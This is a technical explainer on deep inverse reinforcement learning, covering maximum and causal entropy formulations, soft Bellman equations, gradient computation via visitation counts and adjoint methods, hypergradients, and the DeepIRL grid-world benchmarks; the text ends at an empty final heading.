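# Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Its Reliance on Environment Dynamics

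## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and where the transition model enters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function, a rule that scores every step, that would explain an agent's recorded behaviour. The agent is usually an expert. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour with a high total score. Deep IRL methods represent the reward with a neural network. Almost all of them also need a description of how the environment responds to the agent's actions, and much of the difference between methods is in how they obtain that description or work without it.

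People use IRL when a task is easier to demonstrate than to score. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even for putting a peg in a hole, a reward based on camera pixels is awkward to write down. Similarly, many people drive across a city well, but hardly any of them could state how much weight they gave to minutes, left turns and motorway miles when choosing their route.

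### The decision problem and its inverse

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a transition model, a reward and a discount factor. The transition model, or dynamics, gives the probability P(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s. The reward r(s,a) scores taking action a in state s, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

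Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled the roads around Pittsburgh as a Markov decision process. Each of the more than 300,000 states was a road segment, and the 900,000 actions were the moves available at intersections. The destination was an absorbing state, where the trip ends and costs stop. Transitions were deterministic, so a driver who turned left always ended up on the left-hand road. The demonstrations, which are the expert's recorded state-action sequences, came from twelve weeks of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers, which the researchers split into about 13,000 trips.

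The inverse problem is then to find r, given the demonstrations and the rest of the MDP. Stated this way, it has far too many solutions. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal, including the ones the drivers took.

Early methods narrowed the search by assuming a linear reward, a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. The taxi study used 22 features, which measured miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and counted turns of each kind from straight to hard left. A whole route τ with feature counts f(τ) has reward θ·f(τ), where θ is the vector of weights. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that a policy whose expected feature counts equal the expert's earns the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. But many policies can have the same expected counts, so matching the expert's counts does not determine a single policy.

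### Routes weighted by the exponential of their reward

Ziebart's group broke the tie with the principle of maximum entropy: among all distributions over routes that match the drivers' feature counts, take the most spread-out one. For deterministic transitions the answer has a simple form:

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z

Z is the partition function, the sum of exponentiated rewards over all routes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Every possible route keeps some probability, so the model allows for a driver who sometimes takes a poor one. Fitting θ means choosing the weights that make the recorded trips most probable.

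The rival approach at the time assigned probabilities at each junction, based on the best route still available after each turn. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate its flaw with three equally good routes from A to B. One takes its own road out of A, while the other two share a road and split later. The junction-by-junction model gives the first route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

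On 7,403 held-out trips, the maximum entropy model's most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.74% for the best junction-by-junction variant and 72.38% for predicting the fastest route. Most of the gain over the fastest route therefore came from learning what drivers care about besides time, and the choice of probability model added about one percentage point. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a later paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, reports 82.6% after adding context such as time of day, accidents and congestion. Both experiments used a road map as the transition model, so neither tests the method under random transitions.

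### The causal form, and why chance makes a difference

When an action can lead to several places, the 2008 paper multiplies the exponential by the probabilities of the transitions along the route. It presents this formula as an approximation that is good when randomness in the transitions has little effect on behaviour.

The more careful treatment is maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and other co-authors introduced in 2010. Gleave and Toyer explain the change by splitting the entropy of a whole trajectory into two parts, the randomness in the agent's choices and the randomness in what the environment does next. Maximising the total gives credit for actions with unpredictable outcomes, which is an odd thing to assume about a driver. Causal entropy keeps only the randomness in the choices, each conditioned on what the agent knows at that moment. Maximising it subject to the same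 feature-matching constraint leads to three equations, which most of the methods in this field share:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), summing over next states s'

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summing over actions a

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The first two are the soft Bellman equations. Q is the soft Q-function, and V, the soft value function, is the highest achievable sum of reward and policy entropy from state s. They are called "soft" because the second line uses a log-sum-exp where ordinary planning takes a maximum over actions. The log-sum-exp is at least the largest Q and exceeds it by at most the log of the number of actions. In the example of three routes from A to B, if every route has reward R, this excess gives the road that later splits a soft Q of R + log 2, while the lone road has R. The policy therefore takes the splitting road with probability two thirds, and each route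 again has probability one third.

This agreement with the earlier formula follows from the log-probability of a choice, Q − V, which equals r(s,a) + γV(s') − V(s) when the next state is certain. With γ = 1 for simplicity, summing this along a route leaves the total reward minus V(s₀), because every intermediate V appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The probability of the route is therefore exp(total reward) divided by exp V(s₀), which is the 2008 formula with Z = exp V(s₀).

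With random transitions the cancellation fails, because Q contains an average of V over all possible next states while the route passes through only one of them. The 2008 planning step, rewritten in the same notation without discounting, is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ P(s'|s,a) exp V(s')

The non-causal form averages the exponentials of the next-state values and then takes the log, whereas the causal form averages the values themselves. The two are identical when only one next state is possible, but when there are several, the exponential lets the one with the highest value dominate the average.

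Gleave and Toyer illustrate the difference with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can reach its goal, which has a reward of 1, by a long and certain path, or it can try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100. In the causal form, the shortcut has a value of −49.5, and the agent takes it with probability around 10⁻²². In the 2008 form, its value is about 1 − log 2, or 0.31, and the agent takes it one time in three. The 2008 formula in effect lets the agent choose the lucky outcome for a penalty of log 2. With heavy enough discounting (γ below about 0.31 on these numbers), the agent prefers the shortcut under this formula, although the certain path always has the higher expected return.

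In IRL, this problem affects the learned reward as much as the predictions. If drivers avoid a risky shortcut but the model gives the risk almost no weight, the fitting procedure may account for their choice by assigning a low reward to the shortcut's roads themselves. The later paper by Ziebart and colleagues calls the 2008 treatment approximate and moves the average over next states inside the exponent.

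### The same model in economics

Economists had been using these equations for two decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their version, the agent sees a shock for each action at each step, which is a temporary reason to prefer that action. It always picks the action with the highest sum of Q and shock, but its choices look random to the analyst, who cannot observe the shocks. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, standard for modelling maxima), the probability that the agent picks action a is exp(Q − V), and the expected value of the highest sum is the log-sum-exp of the Q values.

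*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models satisfy the same soft Bellman equation when the shocks in one have mean zero and unit scale and the entropy bonus in the other has weight 1. That equation has exactly one bounded solution, so the same reward produces the same policy and the same distribution of observed trajectories in both models. No amount of data on states and actions could therefore distinguish them. A non-zero mean for the shocks would shift every Q-value by the same constant and leave the policy unchanged.

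The stories still differ in what they claim about people. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone cares about the entropy of their own policy. They find it more natural to suppose that a driver who varies her route has reasons the researcher doesn't observe. The purposes differ too. Economists mostly want to predict behaviour after a change with little precedent, such as a cut in Denmark's very high tax on new cars, while machine learning researchers more often want a reward to train an agent on.

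The standard algorithms also share a structure. John Rust's nested fixed point method and maximum entropy IRL both try a set of reward parameters, solve the soft Bellman equation for them, compute the likelihood of the observed choices, and adjust the parameters. IRL researchers call the solving step the inner loop and the adjusting step the outer loop.

### Three uses of the transition model

This procedure uses the transition model to compute the policy by planning backward and the visitation frequencies by propagating forward, and to determine which rewards fit the behaviour.

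Planning backward means solving the soft Bellman equations. With a fixed horizon, the computation starts at the last step and works toward the first. Without one, it repeats the update until the values converge, and each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. In both cases, computing each Q value requires the average of V over next states, weighted by P(s'|s,a). Rawat and Rust note that when any state can follow any other, one sweep takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, for |A| actions and |S| states. Road networks require far fewer because each segment leads to only a few others.

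The forward computation finds the visitation frequencies, which are how often the resulting policy is expected to visit each state. It starts with all the probability on the starting state, repeatedly spreads it over actions according to π and over next states according to P, and sums over time. The outer loop uses these frequencies to compute the expected feature counts, and the gradient for a linear reward is the demonstrated counts minus the expected ones. If the policy under the current weights is expected to cover more miles of local road than the real taxi drivers did, the update lowers the reward for local road. Listing every route would produce the same frequencies, but the number of routes grows exponentially with their length.

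The remaining use of the transition model is in interpreting the demonstrations, which is easier to overlook because no line of the algorithm performs it. For example, a driver may regularly turn onto a certain avenue. If the model predicts that the avenue is usually clear, a wish to save time explains her choice. If it predicts that the avenue is usually jammed, the learner must infer that she likes the avenue for some other reason. The same recorded behaviour therefore leads to a different inferred reward under each model.

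Even with a correct transition model, many rewards are consistent with the same behaviour. A policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free parameters and a reward over state-action pairs has |S||A|, so behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined. Kang restates a result due to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar that, for a fixed P and γ, two rewards yield the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, which is a function of the state minus its discounted expected next value. That expectation is taken under P, so two rewards that no data could distinguish under one transition model can lead to different behaviour under another.

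Economists usually close the gap by assuming a known reward for one action in each state, such as the cost of replacing a bus engine. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed value is wrong, the model will still fit the data perfectly, but its predictions for a changed environment may fail. They also ask whose transition model P is, a question that much of the IRL literature passes over. A driver's choices depend on the transition probabilities she believes, so using the true probabilities assumes that her beliefs are accurate, an assumption economists call rational expectations.

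### From weighted sums to networks

A linear reward can only use the features its designer lists. It can penalize left turns and busy roads, but it cannot add an extra penalty for a left turn on a busy road unless the designer includes that combination as a feature. For a robot that sees through a camera, it is hard to know which features to list. A neural network takes the raw description of the state and learns the features together with the reward.

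The maximum likelihood view makes the linear reward θ·f(s,a) easy to replace. Gleave and Toyer use an arbitrary function r(s,a) with parameters θ instead and leave the soft Bellman equations unchanged, since these require only a number for each state and action. The original justification no longer applies, because without fixed features there are no feature counts to match, but they defend the result on the grounds that it appears to work well in practice. The approach has also scaled to large models. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference reward for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. However, every weight in a network needs a training signal, and the demonstrations contain no reward values to compare the network's output with.

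## Computing the reward gradient from visit counts or soft value derivatives

The network is trained with the gradient of a log-likelihood, the log-probability of the expert's recorded choices under the current reward. Each weight affects the log-likelihood only indirectly, by changing the reward, which changes the soft values and therefore the policy. IRL researchers usually compute the gradient by comparing how often the expert and the learner visit each state, while economists usually differentiate the soft Bellman equations. Both methods give the same gradient, and the link between them explains why it can be computed without backpropagating through the planning computation.

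A small example is enough to check every formula below. From a start state, action a leads to state 1 with probability 0.8 and to state 2 otherwise, while action b always leads to state 2. Both states are terminal and give unknown rewards, r₁ and r₂ respectively, once on arrival. There is no discounting. The expert chooses action a 75% of the time, and the learner initially estimates both rewards as zero.

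### Counting visits

The log-likelihood adds up log π(a|s) over the expert's steps, with weight γᵗ on step t. Gleave and Toyer point out that with γ below 1 this sum is no longer the log of a proper probability, but the weights make the next step work. Since log π = Q − V,

L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ γᵗ (Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ)) ]

Replacing Q by its definition turns each step into the reward, plus γ times the expected V of the next state, minus the V of the current state. The expert acts in the same environment that the transition model describes, so over many demonstrations the V of the state that actually came next averages out to the expected one. The intermediate V terms then cancel on average, as they do exactly along a deterministic route, and only the one at the start is left:

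L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] − V(s₀)

The full log-likelihood of a trajectory also includes the transition log-probabilities, but these do not depend on θ, so they do not affect the gradient. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) interpret the same expression in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* as a return gap, which is the expert's expected reward minus the sum of the reward and entropy that the learner's policy collects.

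The first term is easy to differentiate, because the demonstrations do not change when θ does. For the second, recall that V(s₀) is the highest sum of reward and entropy that any policy can achieve. A small change in θ alters this sum directly, through the reward, and indirectly, through the policy. But the policy is already at its maximum, so the indirect effect is zero to first order (economists call this the envelope theorem). Only the direct effect remains, which is the expected reward gradient along the learner's own trajectories:

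∇L = E_expert[ Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ) ] − E_π[ Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ) ]

Collecting the terms for each state-action pair gives

∇L = Σ (μ_E(s,a) − μ_π(s,a)) ∇r(s,a), summing over states and actions

where μ_E and μ_π are the discounted visitation frequencies of the expert and the learner. For a linear reward, ∇r is the feature vector, and the formula becomes the difference in feature counts from the taxi study. For a network, the difference in frequencies works as an error signal on each output. The reward should rise where the expert goes more often than the learner and fall where the learner goes more often, and ordinary backpropagation carries that signal from the outputs to the weights, as in the training algorithm for deep maximum entropy IRL.

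In the example, the expert reaches state 1 with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 and state 2 with probability 0.4. At zero reward the learner picks each action half the time, so it reaches state 1 with probability 0.4 and state 2 with probability 0.6. The gradient is therefore +0.2 for r₁ and −0.2 for r₂.

### Differentiating the soft Bellman equations

The other calculation never mentions visits. Differentiating the soft Bellman equations with respect to the reward parameters gives

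∇Q(s,a) = ∇r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) ∇V(s'), summing over next states s'

∇V(s) = Σ π(a|s) ∇Q(s,a), summing over actions a

The second line holds because the derivative of a log-sum-exp is a weighted average, where the weights are the policy's action probabilities. Neither line contains a derivative of the policy, so for a fixed policy the equations are linear in ∇V and have the same form as the policy evaluation equations, with the reward's derivative in place of the reward. The gradient of each recorded choice's log-probability is ∇Q(s,a) − ∇V(s), and averaging this over the expert's choices gives ∇L.

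At zero reward in the example, the derivative of Q with respect to r₁ is 0.8 for action a and 0 for action b, so the derivative of V at the start is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The derivative of the log-probability is then 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for a and 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 for b. Weighting these by how often the expert chooses each action, 0.75 and 0.25, gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The same steps for r₂ give −0.2, in agreement with the visit counts.

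Rust's nested fixed point method, from 1987, computes its gradient this way. After the inner loop, it finds the derivative of V with respect to each parameter θᵢ by solving a linear system with one equation per state:

(I − γP_π) ∂V/∂θᵢ = gᵢ

Here P_π is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the current policy, and gᵢ(s) is the average of ∂r(s,a)/∂θᵢ over the policy's actions in state s.

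Oğuz and Bray (2026), in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that a reward with K parameters requires solving K of these systems for the gradient and another K(K + 1)/2 for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A modest network with 10,000 weights therefore requires 10,000 systems for each gradient and about 50 million more for the Hessian. Rust avoided the Hessian in the outer loop, and wrote that the second derivatives are "quite difficult to compute", but his method still solves the K systems at every gradient step.

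Rust did use Newton's method in the inner loop. *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy*, a 2024 paper that applies the nested method to tariffs, describes his advice as running ordinary sweeps first and then switching to Newton steps, although it chooses sweeps for its own algorithm. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) follows Rust because Newton steps are more efficient than sweeps alone. For the soft Bellman equation, each Newton step computes the exact value, including entropy, of following the current policy forever. It does this by solving a linear system in I − γP_π, the same matrix as in the derivative equations. After convergence, a program that has factorised this matrix can reuse the factors for all K derivatives. The computation still grows with K, but more slowly than the number of systems suggests. A table of derivatives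 for 300,000 road segments and 10,000 weights would have three billion entries.

### One linear solve instead of one per weight

Most of that table is unnecessary. The log-likelihood depends on V only through its value at the start, so the gradient needs ∇V(s₀) and nothing else from the table. Let e be the vector of starting probabilities. For each parameter, the required number is

eᵀ (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gᵢ

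The derivative method multiplies from the right, so it needs a new solve for every gᵢ. Multiplying from the left gives dᵀ = eᵀ(I − γP_π)⁻¹, which is the same for all parameters, so the program solves for d once and then multiplies dᵀ by each gᵢ. This is the adjoint method. Backpropagation in neural networks likewise starts from the single output and works back toward the many parameters.

Written out for each state, the equation for d is

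d(s') = e(s') + γ Σ d(s) P_π(s'|s), summing over states s

d(s) is the probability of starting in state s plus the discounted flow into s from all other states, which is the definition of the discounted visitation frequency. Multiplying d(s) by π(a|s) gives μ_π(s,a), and the product of μ_π with the reward gradients is the learner's half of the visit-count formula. The two methods therefore perform the same calculation in a different order.

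Running the derivative computation backward therefore means moving forward in time through the environment. Automatic differentiation through several hundred sweeps of value iteration has to store every sweep and replay them in reverse, but one forward propagation of the policy gives the same result. Using forward propagation saves work on the gradient but not on the planning. Oğuz and Bray note that a traditional estimator with a neural reward still has to solve at least one Bellman equation for every backpropagation.

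With a finite number of demonstrations, the two gradients differ slightly. Gleave and Toyer's cancellation assumes that the recorded next states follow P exactly, which they call a reasonable approximation for large datasets. Suppose there are 100 demonstrations in the example, with 75 choices of a. On average 60 of them reach state 1, but suppose that by chance 66 do. Counting visits now gives a gradient of 0.66 − 0.40 = +0.26 for r₁, while the derivative method still gives +0.2, because it uses the expert's choices and takes the transition probabilities from the model. The extra 0.06 comes from chance transitions, but a learner that counts visits attributes it to the expert's preferences.

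A program can avoid this and still solve only one linear system. It replaces the starting probabilities with a sum over the recorded steps. Each step adds the discounted probabilities of the possible next states and subtracts one at the state where the expert made the choice. Adding the result to the reward gradients along the demonstrations gives the exact gradient for the recorded choices.

### The fitted reward, and what the 2008 form does to it

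The gradient reaches zero when the learner picks a as often as the expert does. The learner's log-odds of picking a over b are Q(a) − Q(b) = 0.8(r₁ − r₂). The expert's odds are three to one, so the fitted gap r₁ − r₂ is ln 3 / 0.8 ≈ 1.37. Only the gap is determined, because adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the learner's choice probabilities unchanged.

The trajectory form from 2008 fits a smaller reward gap to the same data. With r₂ = 0 and x = exp(r₁), it gives the three routes weights of 0.8x (a, then state 1), 0.2 (a, then state 2) and 1 (b, then state 2). The likelihood is highest when the predicted frequency of state 1 matches the expert's, so 0.8x / (0.8x + 1.2) = 0.6. This gives x = 2.25 and a gap of ln 2.25 = 0.81.

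This fit matches the expert's visits but not its choices. Under the fitted form, the learner picks a only two thirds of the time, but then reaches state 1 with probability 0.9 instead of the true 0.8. In effect, part of the expert's success is put down to better luck. If the learner instead takes its policy from the 2008 planning step and moves through the environment with the true probabilities, the odds of a are 0.8x + 0.2. Setting these odds to three gives x = 3.5 and a gap of 1.25, which is closer to 1.37 but still too small.

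### When the inner loop stops early

The derivations assume that the inner loop finds the exact soft-optimal policy, but in practice it stops after some number of sweeps. Kang proves that each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ, so cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes up to 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and up to 459 at γ = 0.99.

An unfinished inner loop does not affect the expert's half of the gradient, because the demonstrations do not depend on planning. All of the error is in the learner's visitation frequencies, which come from a policy that is not optimal for the current reward. In the example, if the reward gap is already at its correct value of 1.37 but the inner loop has not started, the learner still picks each action half the time. The formula therefore gives +0.2 and −0.2 again, and the update widens the gap beyond its correct value.

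A consistent error is worse because it changes the reward the outer loop converges to. Suppose the inner loop always stops when the difference between the two Q-values has reached half its final size. The log-odds of action a are then 0.4(r₁ − r₂), and the gradient reaches zero at a reward gap of 2.75, twice the correct one. The error is hard to notice during training because the learner picks action a 75% of the time, like the expert. But planning to convergence with the learned reward gives a policy that picks action a 90% of the time.

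In longer problems, the distortion can also affect where the outer loop places reward. When values start at zero, k sweeps account for only the rewards of the next k steps. If the expert is heading for a goal farther away than that, reward at the goal cannot influence the planner's early moves, and the outer loop may put reward on the path instead.

The value of the objective is a poor guide to whether the inner loop has run long enough. The policy maximises the soft value, so a small error in the policy lowers that value only to second order but changes the gradient to first order. Suppose the gap is 1.37 and the learner picks action a 70% of the time instead of 75%. Its soft value is about 0.006 below the optimum, but the gradient for r₁ is 0.04 instead of zero. Some methods, such as single-loop maximum likelihood IRL, still stop the inner loop early by design and keep the reward steps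 small enough for the policy to track the changing reward.

### Hypergradients for bilevel problems

IRL is a bilevel problem, in which an outer objective depends on the solution of an inner optimisation. A hypergradient is the derivative of the outer objective with respect to the outer variables, including their effect on the inner solution. The gradient ∇L is a hypergradient with an unusually simple form. The general form becomes relevant when the policy is a neural network with parameters ω, so there is no table of soft values to solve for.

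Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two common ways to compute it. Unrolling differentiates through the steps of the inner optimisation, and it may have to store all of them. Implicit differentiation uses only the end point. At an optimum, the inner gradient is zero, and it has to stay zero when θ changes, which determines how ω must move. The result is

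hypergradient = −(∂²ℓ_in/∂ω∂θ)ᵀ (∂²ℓ_in/∂ω²)⁻¹ (∂ℓ_out/∂ω)

where ℓ_out is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's choices and ℓ_in is the negative of the learner's expected reward plus entropy.

The example policy has one parameter, the log-odds of a. At zero reward, the outer derivative is −0.25, the inner second derivative is 0.25, and the mixed derivative for r₁ is −0.2. The hypergradient is −(−0.2)(1/0.25)(−0.25) = −0.2. Since ℓ_out is a loss to minimise, the update raises r₁ by 0.2, as before.

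Most of the computation and memory goes to the inner Hessian, which has a row and a column for every policy parameter. Sevriukov and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this Hessian equals α times the Fisher information matrix of the policy, where α is the weight on entropy (1 in all the equations above). Computing the Fisher matrix requires only first derivatives, because it is the expected discounted sum over steps of the outer product of ∇log π with itself. To avoid storing this matrix, they compress the vectors ∇log π into a sketch of m directions as the vectors arrive. With d policy parameters, this reduces memory use from order d² to order md.

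Their proof assumes that the inner problem is solved exactly and that the solution's trajectory distribution matches the 2008 trajectory form. When transitions are random, usually no policy can match that form, however large its network. In the example, any non-zero reward gap changes the probability of reaching state 1 after action a under the 2008 form, but no policy can change that probability.

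The identity still holds under the weaker assumption that the network can represent the soft-optimal policy. A policy's shortfall in soft value equals α times the discounted sum, over the states it visits, of its Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) from the soft-optimal policy. The second derivative of that sum at the optimum is the Fisher matrix. The Fisher shortcut is therefore exact only when the network can represent that policy and the inner loop has converged, but in that case the difference in visits already gives the gradient without a Hessian.

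The experiments are also small. Sevriukov and colleagues compared their method with a single-loop baseline on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and on a linear control problem with quadratic costs, using the same amount of computation for each method. They report that their method produced competitive policies and was strong at ranking behaviour by reward. Sketches of moderate size saved memory and could run faster than a solver that used the full Fisher matrix.

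Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, remove the Hessian with a method much closer to Rust's. They define U(s) and W(s,a) as the expected discounted sums of ∇r from a state and a state-action pair, respectively. These functions satisfy the same recurrences as ∇V and ∇Q, and equal them when the policy class can represent every soft-optimal policy. Otherwise, the error in the hypergradient grows in proportion to two measures of how far the best available policy is from the ideal one. The learner estimates U and W from sampled transitions using a form of Q-learning with ∇r in place of the reward, so it does not need to know P.

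This approach also works for outer objectives other than the expert's log-likelihood. Saxena and colleagues' main case is learning a reward from human comparisons between pairs of trajectories generated by the current policy. There the values along a trajectory do not cancel as they do in IRL, so the gradient needs W − U at every step. They prove that about 1/ε² samples are enough to reach accuracy ε, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε³ for the best earlier method. But U and W have one component for every reward parameter, which brings back the computation that the adjoint method removes. A reward network with a million weights would need estimates with a million components at each state.

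Such guarantees also depend on assumptions about the inner problem. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that most analyses of bilevel methods still require the inner objective to be smooth, convex or otherwise well behaved. A policy network's inner objective is generally not convex, so the inner loop can stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. The implicit formula then describes how that local solution changes with the reward.

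## Deep maximum entropy IRL on grid worlds

On a small grid, a program can store one soft value per cell and update them repeatedly until they stop changing. The policy can be computed from these values, so only the reward needs a neural network. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) introduced this approach in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and called it DeepIRL. It keeps the procedure of the taxi study but computes the reward with a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features.

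### The algorithms line by line

The paper splits the method into three short algorithms. Algorithm 1 is the outer loop. Its inputs are the expert's state-action frequencies, the features of every state, the lists of states and actions, the transition model and a discount factor. After choosing initial weights, it repeats these lines:

1. The network computes a reward for every state from that state's features.
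2. Algorithm 2 plans a policy for those rewards (reads the transition model).
3. Algorithm 3 computes how often that policy is expected to visit each state (reads the transition model).
4. The program multiplies each log π(a|s) by the expert's frequency for that pair and adds up the results, which gives the log-likelihood.
5. It subtracts the learner's expected visits from the expert's, state by state. This is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to each reward, for the reasons in the previous section.
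6. Backpropagation carries these differences from the rewards back to the weights.
7. The program updates the weights.

No later line uses the log-likelihood from line 4, so it serves only to monitor progress. The full objective also includes weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights toward zero.

Algorithm 2 is the inner loop. It starts with a value of minus infinity in every state. Each sweep first sets the value of the goal state to zero and then computes

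Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), summing over next states s'

which is the only line of Algorithm 2 that reads the transition model. The next line takes the log-sum-exp of the Q values to get V(s). When the largest change in V falls below a threshold, the algorithm returns the soft-optimal policy.

Algorithm 3 places a probability of 1 on the starting state. At each step it deletes whatever probability has reached the goal, since those trips are over, and moves the rest forward:

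μ(s') at step i+1 = Σ μ(s) π(a|s) P(s'|s,a), summing over s and a, with μ(s) taken at step i

This line also reads the transition model. Adding μ over all steps gives the expected visits.

A working program has to change the published planner in two places. First, the update for Q omits the discount factor, although Algorithm 1 takes it as an input. The omission is harmless when the trip has a destination, but without one the values would never converge. Second, the starting value of minus infinity is safe only when moves are deterministic. If every action might slip to a cell whose value is still minus infinity, the average is also minus infinity, and the goal's value never spreads to its neighbours. Starting from a large negative number avoids this problem.

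### A formula from 2008 and a planner from 2010

Wulfmeier and colleagues define their model with the trajectory formula from the taxi study, but their planner averages the next states' values when computing Q, as maximum causal entropy IRL does. Implementing Algorithm 2 as printed therefore gives the causal form, without the trajectory formula's optimism about lucky outcomes.

The DeepIRL algorithm accepts random transitions, but later descriptions tend to follow its formula, which assumes a deterministic environment. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), for example, lists DeepIRL among the methods that make this assumption.

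The experiments do little to show which form works better. The researchers sampled demonstrations from the optimal policy for the true reward and made 30% of the actions random. As described, the randomness is in the expert's choice of actions, so the transitions could still be deterministic, in which case the two forms agree.

These random actions do test how well the method works when the expert violates its assumptions. A maximum entropy agent makes most of its mistakes where they reduce total reward only slightly, but this expert errs at the same rate everywhere, including next to the cells with the lowest reward.

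### Objectworld

The first benchmark, Objectworld, is a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects on random cells. The agent can step in four directions or stay put. A cell's reward is positive if it is within 3 cells of an object of colour 1 and within 2 cells of an object of colour 2, negative if it is near colour 1 only, and zero otherwise. Any other colours are distractors.

No linear reward can reproduce this rule, even with one feature for "near colour 1" and another for "near colour 2". Suppose the true reward is +1 for a cell near both colours, −1 for a cell near colour 1 alone, and 0 for any other cell. Matching the cells near one colour or neither requires weights of −1 for colour 1 and 0 for colour 2, so a cell near both gets −1 instead of +1.

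The learner received either the distance to the nearest object of each colour or a set of yes-or-no features, one for each colour and distance threshold. The reward network had two hidden layers and computed each cell's reward from that cell's features alone. It had three rivals:

- Linear maximum entropy IRL, the 2008 method.
- Gaussian process IRL, which estimates a state's reward from the rewards at a set of reference states and gives more weight to those with similar features. Sergey Levine and colleagues introduced it in 2011, together with Objectworld.
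- NPB-FIRL, a Bayesian method by Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim, which joins the given features with logical "and" and learns a weight for each combination.

The researchers scored each learned reward by its expected value difference, which is how much true reward an agent loses by acting on the learned reward instead. They also tested each learned reward on new random grids, where a reward that fitted only the old layout would fail.

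The linear method did badly, as expected. The Gaussian process learned a good reward from few demonstrations, while the network needed more to match it with both kinds of features. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not include NPB-FIRL in this comparison, but they cite Choi and Kim's own experiments, in which it performed about as well as the Gaussian process. When Wulfmeier and colleagues added distractor colours, the network overfitted slightly more than the Gaussian process, though they left out those plots for lack of space.

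They argue that the need for more data will not matter for robots that collect it autonomously, but this is less convincing when a person has to provide every demonstration. Their stronger argument is that the time needed to evaluate the network doesn't depend on how many demonstrations it has learned from, while the Gaussian process slows down as its reference set grows.

### Binaryworld

Wulfmeier and colleagues designed the second benchmark, Binaryworld, to be harder. Every cell is randomly red or blue, and a cell's features are the colours in the 3 × 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise, so changing the colour of one cell can switch the reward from positive to negative.

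Each of the other methods performs poorly on this reward for a different reason. If the two colours are equally common and the rewards are +1 and −1, the best linear function of the nine features explains only about 5% of the variance in reward. The Gaussian process assumes that similar features mean similar rewards, but two blocks that differ in a single cell can have opposite rewards. It recovered the correct reward for some of the blocks it had encountered but gave inaccurate rewards for new ones, and its reward map was too smooth. NPB-FIRL cannot express "exactly four" as a short "and" rule, and Wulfmeier and colleagues estimate that it would need 512 rules, one for every possible block.

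A network only has to count. With n for the number of blue cells and [x] for the larger of x and 0, which is what a rectified linear unit computes, the reward is exactly

r = [n − 3] − 3[n − 4] + 3[n − 5] − [n − 6]

Four hidden units are enough, and the trained network recovered the reward map accurately from 128 demonstrations. It outperformed all three competing methods on both the training and the transfer grids. However, the benchmark suits networks especially well, and its designers were proposing a network-based method. The paper reports its results almost entirely as curves and shaded maps, which make the ranking of the methods clear but not the size of the gaps between them.

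### Learning the features as well

In both benchmarks so far, the network received hand-designed features. In a third experiment, it received only the raw map, which records what is on each cell, and had to learn features for distances and neighbourhoods itself. This network had five layers, and the first two used 3 × 3 convolutions, filters that combine each cell with its eight neighbours. It needed more demonstrations than the network with hand-designed features, but its score came close. It could not have scored higher, because the hand-designed features were exactly the ones that define the reward.

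Two such layers make each cell's reward depend on a 5 × 5 window, which is larger than Binaryworld requires. In Objectworld, the window covers 25 of the 29 cells within a straight-line distance of 3, so the network could miss an object exactly three cells away along a row or column.

Convolutions remove the need to design features, but the planner still needs a list of states and a transition model. Rawat and Rust write that these two requirements limit classic maximum entropy IRL to tabular settings, and DeepIRL has the same requirements.

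### A rerun with a smaller rival

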